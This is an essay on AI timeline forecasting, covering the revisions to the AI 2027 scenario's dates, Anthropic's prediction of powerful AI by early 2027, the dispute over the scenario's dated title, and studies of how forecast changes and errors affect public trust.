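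The definition of "AGI" is especially easy to loosen. Henry Papadatos, who runs the French nonprofit SaferAI, told the Irish Examiner that the term made sense when AI could only do narrow things like play chess, but means less now that systems are quite general. That is a good reason to stop using the term in new forecasts, but forecasters still have to judge their old ones by the definition they gave at the time or, if they gave none, by the one most readers would have assumed.

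### Anthropic's prediction for early 2027

Anthropic told the White House's science office in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, and an earlier essay by Amodei added that it would work on its own for days or weeks and run as millions of copies. But it was not clear how anyone would decide whether it had arrived, or how much confidence "expect" was meant to convey.

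Ryan Greenblatt tried to fix this in late 2025, while the date was still more than a year away. In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* he inferred that powerful AI should be able to do three things:

- run AI research with virtually no human help, at least as fast as people would;
- do nearly all the remote scientific research work at any given company in most relevant fields;
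- do the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously could not do any of these by the start of July 2027, he would call the prediction clearly false. He took "expect" to mean about 50%, though he noted that other statements from the company sounded weaker. His own probability was about 6%. He added that a 50% forecast will often fail and one failure should not count for too much, but its supporters must admit the failure.

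This interpretation rules out most ways of redefining the prediction later. It would be hard for Anthropic to say in August 2027 that it had only meant very good coding tools. But the interpretation is Greenblatt's, and it binds Anthropic only as far as Anthropic accepts it. And if AI could automate AI research but not most office work by July 2027, the prediction would be neither clearly false under his rule nor true in any ordinary sense.

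It is quite possible that AI will automate AI research and then stall before reaching expertise in every field. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argued that METR's evidence about Anthropic concerns only the automation of AI research. People with long timelines often think that expertise in every field will also require data that is slow to collect, and METR's report does not address this. If AI does stall, both Anthropic and the AI Futures Project will be tempted to treat success in AI research as success in general.

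Greenblatt also sketched the path that Anthropic's date seemed to require. AI would make research engineers 1.8 times as fast in March 2026, almost three times as fast in June and about five times as fast in September. In an April survey, Anthropic's staff estimated their own coding speed-up at about 4, well ahead of that path. Kokotajlo's August estimate of 2 was well behind it. Whether the prediction looked on course by the summer depended largely on whether one trusted Anthropic employees' estimates of their own productivity.

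### Sceptics who raise the bar

Sceptics can also move the goalposts, by naming a task AI must do before they take it seriously and then naming a harder one once AI does it. Kokotajlo complained in December 2025 that AI had overcome one supposed limit after another in the past ten years.

People sometimes learn from a test's result that the test was a bad one. Douglas Hofstadter speculated in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. In 1996, as IBM's Deep Blue took on the world champion, he said that he used to think chess required thought and now realised that it didn't. He raised his standard for intelligence, but he also said which of his beliefs had been wrong and drew a conclusion about chess that others could dispute.

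A present-day sceptic could make a similar case about software. Greenblatt reported in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* that when results were easy and cheap to check, AI could handle software tasks about twenty times as long as METR's suite suggested. He had expected a factor of about four and said he had been wrong. But on ordinary tasks picked at random inside AI companies, AI's time horizon was two or three times shorter than on METR's suite. A sceptic who had doubted that AI could do months of programming could now reasonably ask about messier work, but to do so honestly, they would have to concede the first point and say what performance on messy work would change their mind before AI achieves it.

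Tadepalli's objection passes this test, because people with long timelines were already disputing the step from AI research to everything else before METR's report came out. A sceptic who first drew the distinction in November 2026 would be harder to believe.

### Forecasts that assume nobody slows down

The AI Futures Project's current forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is a reasonable thing to forecast, particularly for people deciding whether to slow development down, but the assumption gives the forecaster an obvious excuse if the predicted date passes.

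The authors adopted the condition openly in August 2026. They explained that their earlier supplementary materials had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, although some of the authors had assumed they did not. So they did not invent the condition to accommodate Anthropic's decision to delay its next pretraining run, which came more than three months later, on 30 November. But they also can't use it to defend the forecasts they made before August, because they had not agreed on what those forecasts assumed.

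A conditional forecast can also sound more confident than it is. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance of arriving in 2027 if nobody slows down, and a 10% chance if somebody does. If they think a substantial slowdown is 30% likely, their overall probability is

0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45%.

They can call the milestone likely and still expect the year to end without it.

A forecast that assumes nobody slows AI down is also hard to score because governments and companies are most likely to slow it down when it is advancing alarmingly fast. The cases in which nobody does so will therefore include a disproportionate number in which AI progress was disappointing. Anyone who scores the forecast only in those cases will tend to find it too early, even if the forecaster was right about how fast AI could have advanced.

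Forecasters can best guard against this excuse by saying in advance how much delay each kind of slowdown would explain. Lifland did this the day after Anthropic's announcement. He estimated that the longest measure he considered, the industry-wide wait Amodei had suggested, would delay the Superhuman AI Researcher by only about two months. That would move a forecast for the end of 2027 to the end of February 2028 at the latest. If the milestone hasn't been reached by March and nobody has done anything more drastic, the forecasters cannot blame the slowdown.

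Anthropic has less of an excuse than they do. Its forecast of powerful AI by early 2027 did not assume full-speed development, and the company controls one of the things that could make the forecast false.

The AI 2027 forecasters could also claim that their warning caused the delay. Valentine pointed out in 2025 that if the scenario failed to come true, people could say it failed because it went viral, and take that as a reason to keep sounding the alarm. Some forecasts do defeat themselves, as when a flood warning leads a town to build a wall, but then the wall is visible evidence of the response. Forecasters who claim this kind of success should be able to name who slowed down, when and by how much, and show that the warning influenced them. They should also count any ways in which their warnings sped AI up. Valentine suspected that two decades of warnings had, if anything, sped AI up,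 partly by helping to inspire the founding of OpenAI.

Other forecasters account for a possible slowdown when they set their dates. FutureSearch doubted that Anthropic could be the leading company in AI 2027's scenario, partly because Anthropic would probably be willing to slow down at certain levels of risk. FutureSearch is forecasting what will happen, whereas the AI Futures Project now forecasts what would happen if nobody chose to slow down. If governments impose a long pause in 2027 and the milestones come late, FutureSearch can fairly claim that it was right, but the AI Futures Project can claim only that its forecast wasn't tested.

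## What a year in the title tells readers

Most people who accused the AI 2027 authors of moving their date were comparing a new forecast with the year in the title. Everyone who heard of AI 2027 saw or heard that year, but they had to open a footnote, read the launch post or listen to an interview to learn that the authors' medians were later. Whether the title misled people depends on what the authors meant by it and how a reasonable reader would have understood it.

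### Scenarios and forecasts

A *scenario* describes one possible course of events in detail, while a *forecast* gives probabilities for many. A writer can think a scenario is the best single story available and still expect much of it to be wrong. If a scenario has ten details, each with a 70% chance of being right given the ones before, the chance that all ten are right is less than 3%. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, repeated an earlier objection that the future was far more likely to depart from the AI 2027 scenario than to follow it. He was right, but that objection applies to any scenario this detailed.

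A year can also be part of a scenario without being a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues compared their task to predicting how a third world war in 2027 would go, and armies that rehearse such a war aren't predicting that it will start that year. The AI Futures Project later called another scenario *AI 2040*, although Kokotajlo's and Lifland's median dates for AGI both fell years before 2040.

AI 2027  uses the year as more than a setting. It presents its scenario as the team's best guess, states accuracy as an aim, and was published with a timelines model. titotal thought this set it apart from other short stories about AI. Alexander's launch post on Astral Codex Ten both supported and qualified the 2027 date. Its subtitle was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Alexander summarised the story as what "we think" will happen, with an intelligence explosion in 2027, then asked whether the team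 really thought things would move that fast and answered, "Sort of no". He ended by hoping readers would find a "3-5 year timeline" plausible, which from April 2025 means 2028 to 2030.

The authors forecast that 2027 was roughly the most likely year for powerful AI. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI 144: Thanks for the Models*, the team gave powerful AI by 2027 a probability of roughly 30% when the scenario came out, with Kokotajlo at about 40% and the others somewhat lower.

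Some readers took it as a much stronger claim. Less than a day after the launch, the Chinese outlet New Intelligence Era ran a headline saying that superintelligence would take over the world in 2027. That was a careless reading. None of the authors thought AGI was more likely than not to arrive by the end of 2027, but someone who knew only the title and the phrase "best guess" could reasonably have concluded that they did.

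### How the team chose the name

The team had a full draft by December 2024. Kokotajlo's median slipped to 2028 during the months of editing that followed, and they considered moving the story back by about a year but decided against the extra work. Alexander said the year "would be annoying to change". Kokotajlo later said that the change would not really have affected the story's implications, and that they would have made it if their modelling had convinced them 2027 was implausible.

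This is a reasonable defence of the dates in the story but a weaker defence of the title, because a story set in 2027 doesn't need the year in its title and the team could have changed it quickly.

The team had surveyed its members about possible names. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", his second "Crunchtime 2027" and his third "What Superintelligence Looks Like". He liked the first because he saw the new scenario as the promised sequel to "What 2026 Looks Like", his well-regarded 2021 post, which stopped before the end of its story. By the time of the survey, colleagues had also convinced him that the title should be short and include "27". He now thinks that only his third choice would have been better than "AI 2027".

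Even his third choice would have kept the year, since its proposed web address was superintelligence2027.com. That title would also have described the contents less well. Someone in the same discussion pointed out that only about seven paragraphs of the scenario describe what superintelligence is like, and nearly all the rest is about when powerful AI will arrive.

So the team deliberately kept the year in the title after Kokotajlo changed his mind. One author later said that they had expected far fewer readers and had put much of their effort into attracting more. Lifland told AXRP that the attention was at about the 90th percentile of what he had expected, and that the name helped focus readers on timelines more than the team had anticipated.

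*AI 2027* has two endings partly because, according to Lifland, its authors worried that a single one would make them look more confident than they were. They could have asked whether putting a year in the title would have the same effect. In another discussion, a commenter called the public's focus on the timeline very predictable, which seems right when the title consists of "AI" and a date.

### The reaction in November 2025

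In November 2025, Kokotajlo wrote on X that the authors' timelines were already longer than 2027 when they published *AI 2027*, and were now a bit longer still. An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon replied, "bro what." Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) listed the exchange first and commented that the title had "suggested a clear takeaway", that AGI would arrive by 2027 if trends continued. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, posted that "timelines keep expanding". Marcus described Krishnan as furious at having been misled, and declared the scenario officially postponed.

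These critics made two different complaints. Marcus's "postponed" and Krishnan's "expanding" refer to the change in the forecast, and a forecaster is entitled to change a date for good reasons. Roon was apparently reacting to the fact that, at publication, the authors already expected AGI later than the year on the cover. New evidence can't excuse that gap, because the gap was there from the start.

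Krishnan's reaction is more worrying for the authors. They wanted to reach people in government, and an official who works on AI policy seems to have taken 2027 as their prediction. If Marcus described his mood accurately, the title gave Krishnan a false impression, and he then lost some trust in the authors because of it.

Marcus also described Kokotajlo's views imprecisely. He wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI probably wouldn't arrive this decade, but Kokotajlo had said "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". If the decade ends with 2029, that is only just consistent with "probably not". Marcus treated a forecast close to even odds as agreement with his own scepticism, much as other readers had treated a 30% or 40% chance as a firm prediction.

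Some people demanded a new title or even a retraction. Mowshowitz thought both demands unreasonable, since estimates change and repeatedly editing a scenario's dates to match would confuse readers. He was right, because by November 2025 a new title would have hidden what the authors originally published, and critics would have had better reason to accuse them of moving the goalposts.

### Yudkowsky, Habryka and Barak

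Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest and best-known writers on the dangers of superintelligence, shares the alarm expressed in *AI 2027* but objected to its title. He wrote on LessWrong that the title sacrificed credibility "come 2027" for short-term gains, at the expense of more cooperative people, and accused its authors of "pretending to be a prophet". He has long disliked people trading timelines, which he compares to astrological signs.

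Yudkowsky had not complained about the title before publication because he expected complaining to have no effect. Kokotajlo replied that the team had interviewed Yudkowsky for advice early in the project and would probably have chosen another title if he had objected. Yudkowsky accepted that his silence might have been a mistake.

Part of his argument is that the title also affects people other than the authors. The authors get the attention in 2025, but if 2027 passes quietly, everyone who warns about AI may lose credibility, including people who never gave a date. This can happen even if the authors are sincere.

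Habryka disagreed, arguing that people who believe timelines are that short should say so loudly and publicly, so that others can treat the problem with appropriate urgency and so that they can be corrected if they turn out to be wrong. He thought he had somewhat influenced how the team did AI 2027, but he was not defending his own forecast, since his timelines are much longer.

This is a good answer to someone who thinks forecasters should keep their dates to themselves. It is a weaker defence of this title, because the authors did not quite believe that timelines were that short. They could have followed Habryka's advice by loudly announcing a 30% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, which is already alarming. The title also makes it harder to correct them, because if 2027 ended without AGI, that would seem to refute them but would count only weakly against what they believed.

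Another participant in the discussion doubted that Yudkowsky had avoided the problem himself. Yudkowsky says he never claimed to know when AGI would come, but the commenter inferred a median of 2028 to 2030 from a bet he had made about 2030, a tweet about children not living to see kindergarten, and his habit of attacking late dates much more often than early ones. Whether or not that inference is fair, readers will look for a date in any urgent warning. If the author doesn't give one, they will guess, and nobody can check the guess against a stated forecast.

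The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought the timelines in "AI 2027" were too aggressive but told its authors not to worry much about the title. He argued that if AI has advanced so far by the end of 2027 that no one expects it to remain a "normal technology", nobody will hold the title against them, and if it hasn't, calling the paper "AI 2029" wouldn't have helped. The phrase "normal technology" comes from Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that AI is important in the way the internet is, rather than something that will suddenly overturn everything.

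Barak is probably right that the authors' reputation will depend more on the state of the world than on the wording of a title. But he didn't consider the obvious alternative, a title with no year. He also left out a case between his two, in which AI is plainly transforming software and science at the end of 2027 but is not superintelligent. Many people would then take the warning seriously and still quote the title as a failed prediction. Some critics were already holding the title against the authors two years before the deadline.

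### Did the year win attention?

The main argument for the title is that it drew attention. One defender in the same discussion said that the alternatives would have drawn less, and that the title was probably worth it even if AGI comes later, provided readers understood the dangers and found the sequence of events believable.

Nobody can test this, because the scenario came out only once and under one title. It also had other advantages, including Kokotajlo's record and Alexander's large readership. Lifland told AXRP that Alexander was probably a very large contributor to the success, having rewritten several drafts to make them more engaging. Lifland was also disappointed that so few good alternative scenarios followed, although one of the team's aims had been to give others something concrete to argue with.

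Lifland thinks many readers moved in the right direction, towards believing that AGI could arrive soon. Suppose a reader gave AGI by the end of 2027 a 2% chance before seeing AI 2027, and the authors' average was 30%. Moving to 40% because of the title would bring the reader much closer to the authors' view, but moving to 80% would leave them further from it than they began. One commenter on LessWrong feared something like the second case, arguing that most people treat a 10% chance of catastrophe as either nothing or a certainty. A dated title moves readers like that from ruling out AGI by that date to treating it as certain.

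### The footnote, the interviews and the added paragraph

The first footnote described the authors' median as only "somewhat longer" than the scenario and referred readers to the timelines forecast for details. But that document gave the AGI medians of Lifland and Jurkovic, who wrote it, and not that of Kokotajlo, the lead author of the scenario. One of the team conceded this in the comments on *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*.

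Kokotajlo had posted his new median before publication, and he explained the difference between a mode and a median to the journalist Kevin Roose in one of his first interviews about the scenario. He later said he hadn't expected people to make such a big deal of it. But his explanations helped only the people who came across them. One critic of the forecast laughed at how small and easy to miss the footnote was, but agreed that the authors hadn't misrepresented anything.

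On 22 November 2025, after the argument on X, the authors added a paragraph to the introduction saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would arrive, that 2027 had been their modal year at publication, and that their medians had been "somewhat longer". This was an improvement because it put the point in the main text and explained "modal" as "most likely".

But the paragraph still contains no probability or median. The words "somewhat longer" link to a tutorial on skewed histograms rather than to a date. Another link is supposed to lead to the group's latest forecasts but still goes to numbers from January 2026, although the group has since published three more sets. Mowshowitz suggested stating the current median and mode in the note and keeping a record of changes. He also proposed adding a fifth box to the four at the top of the page, with the authors' current best prediction, but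 it has not been added.

Another critic told one of the authors that extra disclaimers wouldn't help, because a story told month by month, with citations, statistics and a long list of supporting research, looks precise even with them. The author conceded that the team probably should have made its uncertainty clearer at launch or taken the time to move the story's events to later dates. The critic was right about vague disclaimers such as "somewhat longer", but a stated probability would have been hard to misread.

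The paragraph also couldn't reach people who never opened the page, and two months later the Irish Examiner and other papers were still comparing the group's new dates with 2027. The authors had answered the charge that they concealed their medians, but they hadn't corrected the impression the title gave.

### Does the return to 2027 vindicate the title?

In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that the intelligence explosion looked set to happen in 2027 "after all". If they are right, the title will mostly avoid the loss of credibility that Yudkowsky feared, and hardly anyone will care that Kokotajlo's median was once 2028. The announcement matters to both Yudkowsky's objection and Barak's reply because both are about how the title will look at the end of 2027.

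A quiet 2027 would have no bearing on Roon's objection, because it would not make the title any more misleading than it was when it appeared. Whether the title gave a fair impression of the authors' beliefs depends on what they believed in April 2025. A weather forecaster who thinks there is a 30% chance of rain and runs the headline "Rain Tomorrow" has misreported the forecast, even if it does rain.

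The words "after all" unhelpfully suggest that the group had predicted 2027, abandoned that forecast and then returned to it, an impression the authors had tried to correct a year earlier. But the new headline is more accurate than the old title in another respect, because this time everyone who signed the post thought the milestone would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody substantially slowed development.

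## What a revised date costs the forecaster in credibility

A forecaster who publishes a date can lose credibility in three ways. The date may turn out wrong. The forecaster may change it, which can look like indecision or an attempt to avoid being proved wrong. Readers may also decide that the forecaster was never as sure as they sounded.

Forecasters can lose credibility by being inconsistent, being wrong or overstating their case, but these problems don't always occur together. A forecaster who keeps a bad date for twenty years never looks inconsistent but ends up wrong. Honest probabilities can change every month without the forecaster having overstated anything. By late 2026, *AI 2027* had lost credibility mostly because its authors had changed their dates and because of the year in its title. The deadline for its main milestones was still about a year away.

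A forecaster who sticks to an old date in order to look steady is more likely to end up wrong, which can also damage their credibility. Even for someone who cares only about reputation, whether sticking to the date is worthwhile depends on how much trust people withdraw after a revision and how much they withdraw after a wrong forecast. Nobody appears to have run an experiment that shows people a revised AI timeline and measures their trust in the forecaster. The nearest evidence concerns snow, tornadoes, sea levels, a volcano, a pandemic and a competition for start-up companies.

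### Errors usually cost more than changes

Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, had psychology students advise schools on whether to close for snow. In each round the students saw Monday's and Tuesday's forecasts of Wednesday's snowfall, and were to advise closing if they expected six inches or more. They lost 2 points for closing a school and 6 for leaving one open in heavy snow, and could earn money for the points they had left. They then learned how much snow had fallen and rated their trust in the forecasts on a six-point scale. Tuesday's forecast sometimes repeated Monday's and sometimes differed from it, and it was sometimes exactly right and sometimes two inches off.

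| Experiment | Participants | Trust lost when the forecast changed | Trust lost when the final forecast was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 363 | 0.14 points (d = 0.24) | 0.42 points (d = 0.79) |
| Second | 162 | 0.20 points (d = 0.34) | 0.39 points (d = 0.69) |
| Third | 158 | 0.35 points (d = 0.61) | 0.45 points (d = 0.79) |

The figure d compares the size of an effect with the spread in people's ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

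Errors reduced trust more than changes did in all three experiments, but the gap narrowed as the researchers improved the design. In the first experiment, half of the changes were an inch and stayed on the same side of the six-inch line, so they didn't affect what a student should advise. In the third, every change and every error was two inches and crossed the line, and a change reduced trust more than three-quarters as much as an error did. Revisions to AI dates are probably more like the changes in the third experiment, since moving a date from 2027 to the early 2030s would alter many people's plans.

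Burgeno and Joslyn concluded that forecasters should update, mainly because students put more trust in a forecast that had changed and was right than in one that had stayed the same and was wrong. The difference was clear in the first two experiments, but in the third it was only 0.10 points and could have been due to chance.

The students also evidently took a changed forecast as a sign that the forecaster was unsure, and became more cautious. In the first experiment, they gave the newer forecast about seven times as much weight as the older one and expected a wider range of snowfall when the two differed. In the second, when the latest forecast was four inches, they advised closing 23% of the time if the forecast had changed and 9% of the time if it hadn't.

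When the forecasts were more realistic, revising them no longer reduced trust. Burgeno and Joslyn (2023), in *The Impact of Forecast Inconsistency and Probabilistic Forecasts on Users’ Trust*, gave 398 students 130 pairs of forecasts, most of them unaltered, from a real snowstorm in the eastern United States. Each inch of error raised the odds of a lower trust rating by about 15%. But each inch by which the forecast had changed lowered those odds by about 7%, which surprised the researchers. They suggested that the changes had alerted people to the uncertainty. The researchers did not set most of the changes themselves, so some other feature of the revised forecasts may explain the extra trust. Even so, the result makes it hard to argue that revisions reliably damage trust.

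Both papers measured *calculative trust*, which is confidence in the quality of a forecast. Psychologists distinguish this from *relational trust*, which depends on what people think of the forecaster's intentions. Hardly anyone suspects a weather forecaster of trying to frighten people about snow, but some critics of AI 2027 thought its authors had misled them. The snow experiments may therefore understate how much credibility a forecaster loses when readers begin to doubt the forecaster's honesty.

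### Tornado warnings and false alarms

If 2027 passes quietly, many people will remember AI 2027 as a false alarm. Weather services have worried for decades that people learn to ignore warnings after false alarms. Insurance Journal's *How ‘Crying Wolf’ in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015) describes a laboratory experiment in which LeClerc and Joslyn varied how often people received false alarms and measured the effect on their trust and decisions. According to Burgeno and Joslyn's summary of the results, including a probability with the warning preserved more trust than making false alarms rarer, and also made people more likely to comply.

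Studies of real tornado warnings disagree about how much harm false alarms do. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared tornadoes in parts of the United States with different false-alarm rates. It estimated that raising an area's false-alarm ratio by one standard deviation increased expected deaths by 12% to 29%. This suggests that people who have heard too many false alarms are slower to take shelter, although the study measured casualties and could only infer what people had thought.

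For *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019), Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed 4,162 residents of the southeastern United States and found that the false-alarm rate for tornado warnings in a person's county did not predict whether they would take shelter. People's beliefs about how often local warnings were false did not correlate with the actual rates, and on average they thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. About three-quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms, so the public can evidently tolerate many of them.

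AI forecasters can take only limited comfort from this. People in the southeastern United States know that tornadoes are real, and they get many warnings from the same agency. No one has lived through an AI takeover, and many people have heard only one dated warning about it. If that warning seems to fail, they will have no successful ones to weigh against it.

### What people read into a change

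A revised forecast also affects what people expect the next one to be. Hohle and Teigen reported this "trend effect" in 2015 and explored its limits in *When probabilities change* (2018). In one of the 2015 experiments, 62 students in Norway read about a fictional climate scientist who now expected the sea to rise 40 centimetres by 2100. Students told that her earlier estimate was 20 centimetres expected her next to be about 50, while those told it was 60 expected about 37. Only about one answer in six kept the estimate at 40.

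In a second experiment, with 243 Americans, about 68% of people extended the trend in a computer model's forecasts, compared with 73% for a human expert's. The students' inference might therefore not be explained by a belief that human experts revise too slowly, as the economic forecasters in Nordhaus's studies did. People seem to expect a forecast that has moved to keep moving in the same direction, even though a forecaster who expected further movement should already have included it in the latest forecast.

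Extrapolating from a forecaster's past revisions can make a revision seem larger than it was. Kokotajlo's median date for AGI moved from 2028 to the end of 2029 and then to 2030 during 2025. A reader who expects the trend to continue will take his 2030 to mean 2031 or 2032. In 2026, when each new date was earlier than the last, the same habit would lead readers to expect AGI even sooner than the forecasters did.

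People are sometimes right to distrust a forecaster whose numbers keep moving. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, KQED reported that the results of a widely followed model of US deaths were fluctuating and that epidemiologists thought the model was flawed. A reader who had noticed only the fluctuations would have been right to distrust it. The AI Futures Project's models have also had serious faults, so some loss of trust in their output is fair.

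A person who changes their mind also reveals something about themselves. *The self-presentational consequences of upholding one's stance in spite of the evidence* (John, Jeong and colleagues, 2019) examined a competition in which 84 entrepreneurs pitched to investors, who sometimes confronted them with facts that contradicted their claims. The odds of reaching the final were 5.87 times as high for the 20 who backed down as for the 64 who didn't. Since 22 entrepreneurs reached the final, this works out at 11 of the 20 and 11 of the 64.

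Better entrepreneurs may simply be quicker to admit a mistake, so this doesn't prove that backing down helped them. But in experiments, John and colleagues found that observers saw people who refused to back down as confident but unintelligent, which made observers less willing to invest in their ideas or hire them. Harvard later investigated data in other papers by one of the four authors, Francesca Gino, which is a reason to want an independent replication. In *The effect of seeing scientists as intellectually humble on trust in scientists*, a different team, Koetke, Schumann and colleagues (2024), found that people trusted scientists more if they saw them as intellectually humble, which is compatible with the earlier result.

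John and colleagues found that backing down helped when the question had a factual answer, but on matters of opinion, observers thought less of the judgement of people who gave way. A date for AGI falls somewhere between fact and opinion. In April 2026, when Kokotajlo moved his coding date earlier, he could cite new measurements of AI's time horizon, so he probably looked like someone responding to facts. His move to the end of 2029 the previous August was a judgement call after discussions with another researcher. An outsider could easily think he had been talked out of an opinion, even if the other researcher had the better argument.

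### Sounding more certain than one is

The wording of a forecast can affect whether people forgive the forecaster. In *When Unlikely Outcomes Occur*, Jenkins, Harris and Lark gave 291 people a scenario in which a volcanologist predicted how far lava from an erupting volcano would flow. Participants read that the lava was "unlikely" to reach 3.5 kilometres, that there was a "20% likelihood" it would, or both phrases in either order. In the scenario, the lava then flowed further than that.

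The volcanologist lost credibility in every group, least with "20% likelihood" and most with "unlikely". People who had seen only the number also thought the prediction was less incorrect. Putting "unlikely" first and the number in brackets did significantly worse than the number alone. In further experiments, probability ranges did about as well as single figures.

Jenkins and colleagues think "unlikely" causes trouble because people hear it as close to "impossible". In earlier studies, people asked to complete a sentence about how far a flood was "unlikely" to reach tended to choose a distance beyond any in the records they had seen. The word also makes people focus on the event not happening, whereas "20% likelihood" makes them focus on it happening.

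Erdil put the chance of AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%. If AGI does arrive before 2029, someone who called that unlikely will therefore look worse than Erdil. The AI 2027 authors, by contrast, gave AGI by the end of 2027 a probability of 30% or 40%, and it may not arrive by then. Stating a number would probably have served them better than putting a year in a title, but this experiment can't confirm that. If the number helped partly by drawing attention to an event that then happened, that attention would count against a forecaster when the event doesn't happen.

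A forecaster who gives a confident date for AGI may win attention at first and lose trust when revising it. Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, found a similar pattern in five survey experiments on COVID-19 projections with more than 6,000 Americans. Playing down the uncertainty could increase support for policies based on the science, and emphasising it could sometimes reduce trust. But when people learned that scientists had reversed a projection, this could cancel the gain or leave trust lower.

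Hedging may also reduce a forecaster's credibility. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) hypothesised in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency* that stating uncertainty reduces trust most among people whose beliefs the evidence supports. If so, a forecaster who stresses the uncertainty about AGI in 2027 may lose the trust of readers who already expect it soon.

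Kreps and Kriner also tested the effect of criticism from politicians. *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models* (Dolan, 2020) reports that support for using the models fell by 13% after people read a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, played them down. Support for science in general fell too. Criticism from Republicans had little effect, perhaps because people expected it. If opinion about AI works similarly, Yudkowsky's attack on the title of AI 2027 should have hurt its authors more than any criticism from officials who want faster AI development, at least among people who know that he shares the authors' alarm.

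### Why forecasters might revise too little

On a Wednesday in October 2016, forecasters warned that destructive winds would hit western Washington State that Saturday. By late Friday they could see that the chance of an extreme storm was falling, but they didn't immediately downgrade the forecast, because they wanted to preserve trust by staying consistent. Saturday was windy but not extreme, and critics accused them of gross exaggeration. Burgeno and Joslyn say that there are many similar cases and that NOAA, the US weather agency, regards consistency as important.

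The ratings from Burgeno and Joslyn's third experiment show how this temptation arises. Suppose that either the new forecast or the old one will turn out right, and that the forecaster gives the new one a probability of r. The average trust ratings in the experiment were 3.70 for an unchanged forecast that was right, 3.11 for an unchanged one that was wrong, 3.21 for a changed one that was right and 2.89 for a changed one that was wrong. The expected ratings are therefore

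keep the old forecast: 3.11r + 3.70(1 − r)

publish the new one: 3.21r + 2.89(1 − r).

Publishing the new forecast earns more trust than keeping the old one only if r is above about 0.89. A forecaster who wanted to be right would switch once r passed 0.5. Between those values, someone who cared only about the next trust rating would keep a forecast they believed was probably wrong. Using the ratings from the first experiment lowers the 0.89 threshold to about 0.66. If changes raise trust, as they did in the 2023 study, the forecaster has no incentive to keep the old forecast.

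In *Why Are Professional Forecasters Biased?* (1996), the economists Tilman Ehrbeck and Robert Waldmann develop a more strategic version of this idea. A skilled forecaster has good information early, so their first forecast needs little correction. A less skilled one starts further off and has to make larger changes. Clients see these changes long before they learn the outcome, and may use them to judge skill. A less skilled forecaster therefore has a reason to publish a smaller revision than their new information warrants, accepting a larger error later to look competent now.

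Clients seem to judge forecasters by how consistent their estimates are. Burgeno and Joslyn cite Falk and Zimmermann (2017), who found that people take consistency between two estimates as a sign of skill. This judgment has some basis, since the forecasters who made frequent, small updates in the tournament studied by Atanasov and colleagues were the most accurate.

But their theory failed when Ehrbeck and Waldmann tested it on professional forecasts of US Treasury bill rates. If forecasters were imitating their most skilled colleagues, their biases should have resembled those colleagues' habits, but they resembled the habits of the least accurate forecasters. Ehrbeck and Waldmann concluded that ordinary errors of judgement explained the biases better than strategy did. So although forecasters have a plausible motive to revise too little, many who do so may honestly have failed to change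 their minds enough.

A forecaster may stick to a date out of embarrassment, without any strategic motive. John and colleagues found that people often refused to back down even though they could predict how others would judge them for refusing. They backed down more readily when they could do so in relative privacy. A forecaster known for a particular date lacks that privacy because any change will attract attention.

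In AI forecasting, fear of embarrassment could also affect the first date a forecaster gives. Someone who in 2025 predicted AGI in 2027 faced a public test within three years, while someone who predicted 2045 could be wrong for a long time before anyone noticed, unless AGI arrived early. A forecaster who wants to avoid ridicule would therefore choose the later date. This may have contributed to forecasters' underestimates of recent progress, although Todd attributes his own mainly to uncertainty about which trend would continue. But early dates attract readers, so nobody can say in general whether concern for reputation makes AI forecasts earlier or later.

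The AI Futures Project published new dates three times in 2026, so it doesn't seem too afraid to revise. Its members have revised several times in a row in the same direction, which could be a sign of fear, but slow learning would produce the same pattern just as easily.

### Sacks, Krishnan and the people they criticised

In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5 after heavy promotion, and many people found it disappointing. Two US officials treated the disappointment as a refutation. David Sacks, the Trump administration's AI czar, declared, "The Doomer narratives were wrong." Krishnan, the White House adviser, called the idea of imminent AGI a harmful distraction that was now "effectively proven wrong". Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred* quotes both statements to introduce interviews with people who work on AI safety. MIT Technology Review published the interviews in a package on correcting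 AI hype, with *The great AI hype correction of 2025* (2025) as the lead article.

Nothing had proved the idea wrong, since even AI 2027's date was still more than a year away. A disappointing model was some evidence against very short timelines, and the safety researchers seem to have treated it that way. The article's journalist spoke to 20 people who study or advocate AI safety and governance, and most said their timelines had lengthened slightly over the past year. Jeffrey Ladish, an AI researcher, said, "Thank God we have more time."

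It is also unclear whether the officials ever trusted these forecasts. The article places them in a camp that fears overregulation will smother the AI industry, and people in that camp had reason to welcome a later date whatever they believed before. Krishnan was reportedly furious with the AI 2027 authors that November, which suggests he took the prediction seriously but not that he believed it.

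Like Yudkowsky, Helen Toner and David Krueger worried that a failed short-timeline forecast would also hurt the credibility of people who had never made one. Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told MIT Technology Review that she feared a "boy-who-cried-wolf moment." Krueger, an AI researcher, expected that if 2027 looked normal, people would think the whole worldview had been falsified.

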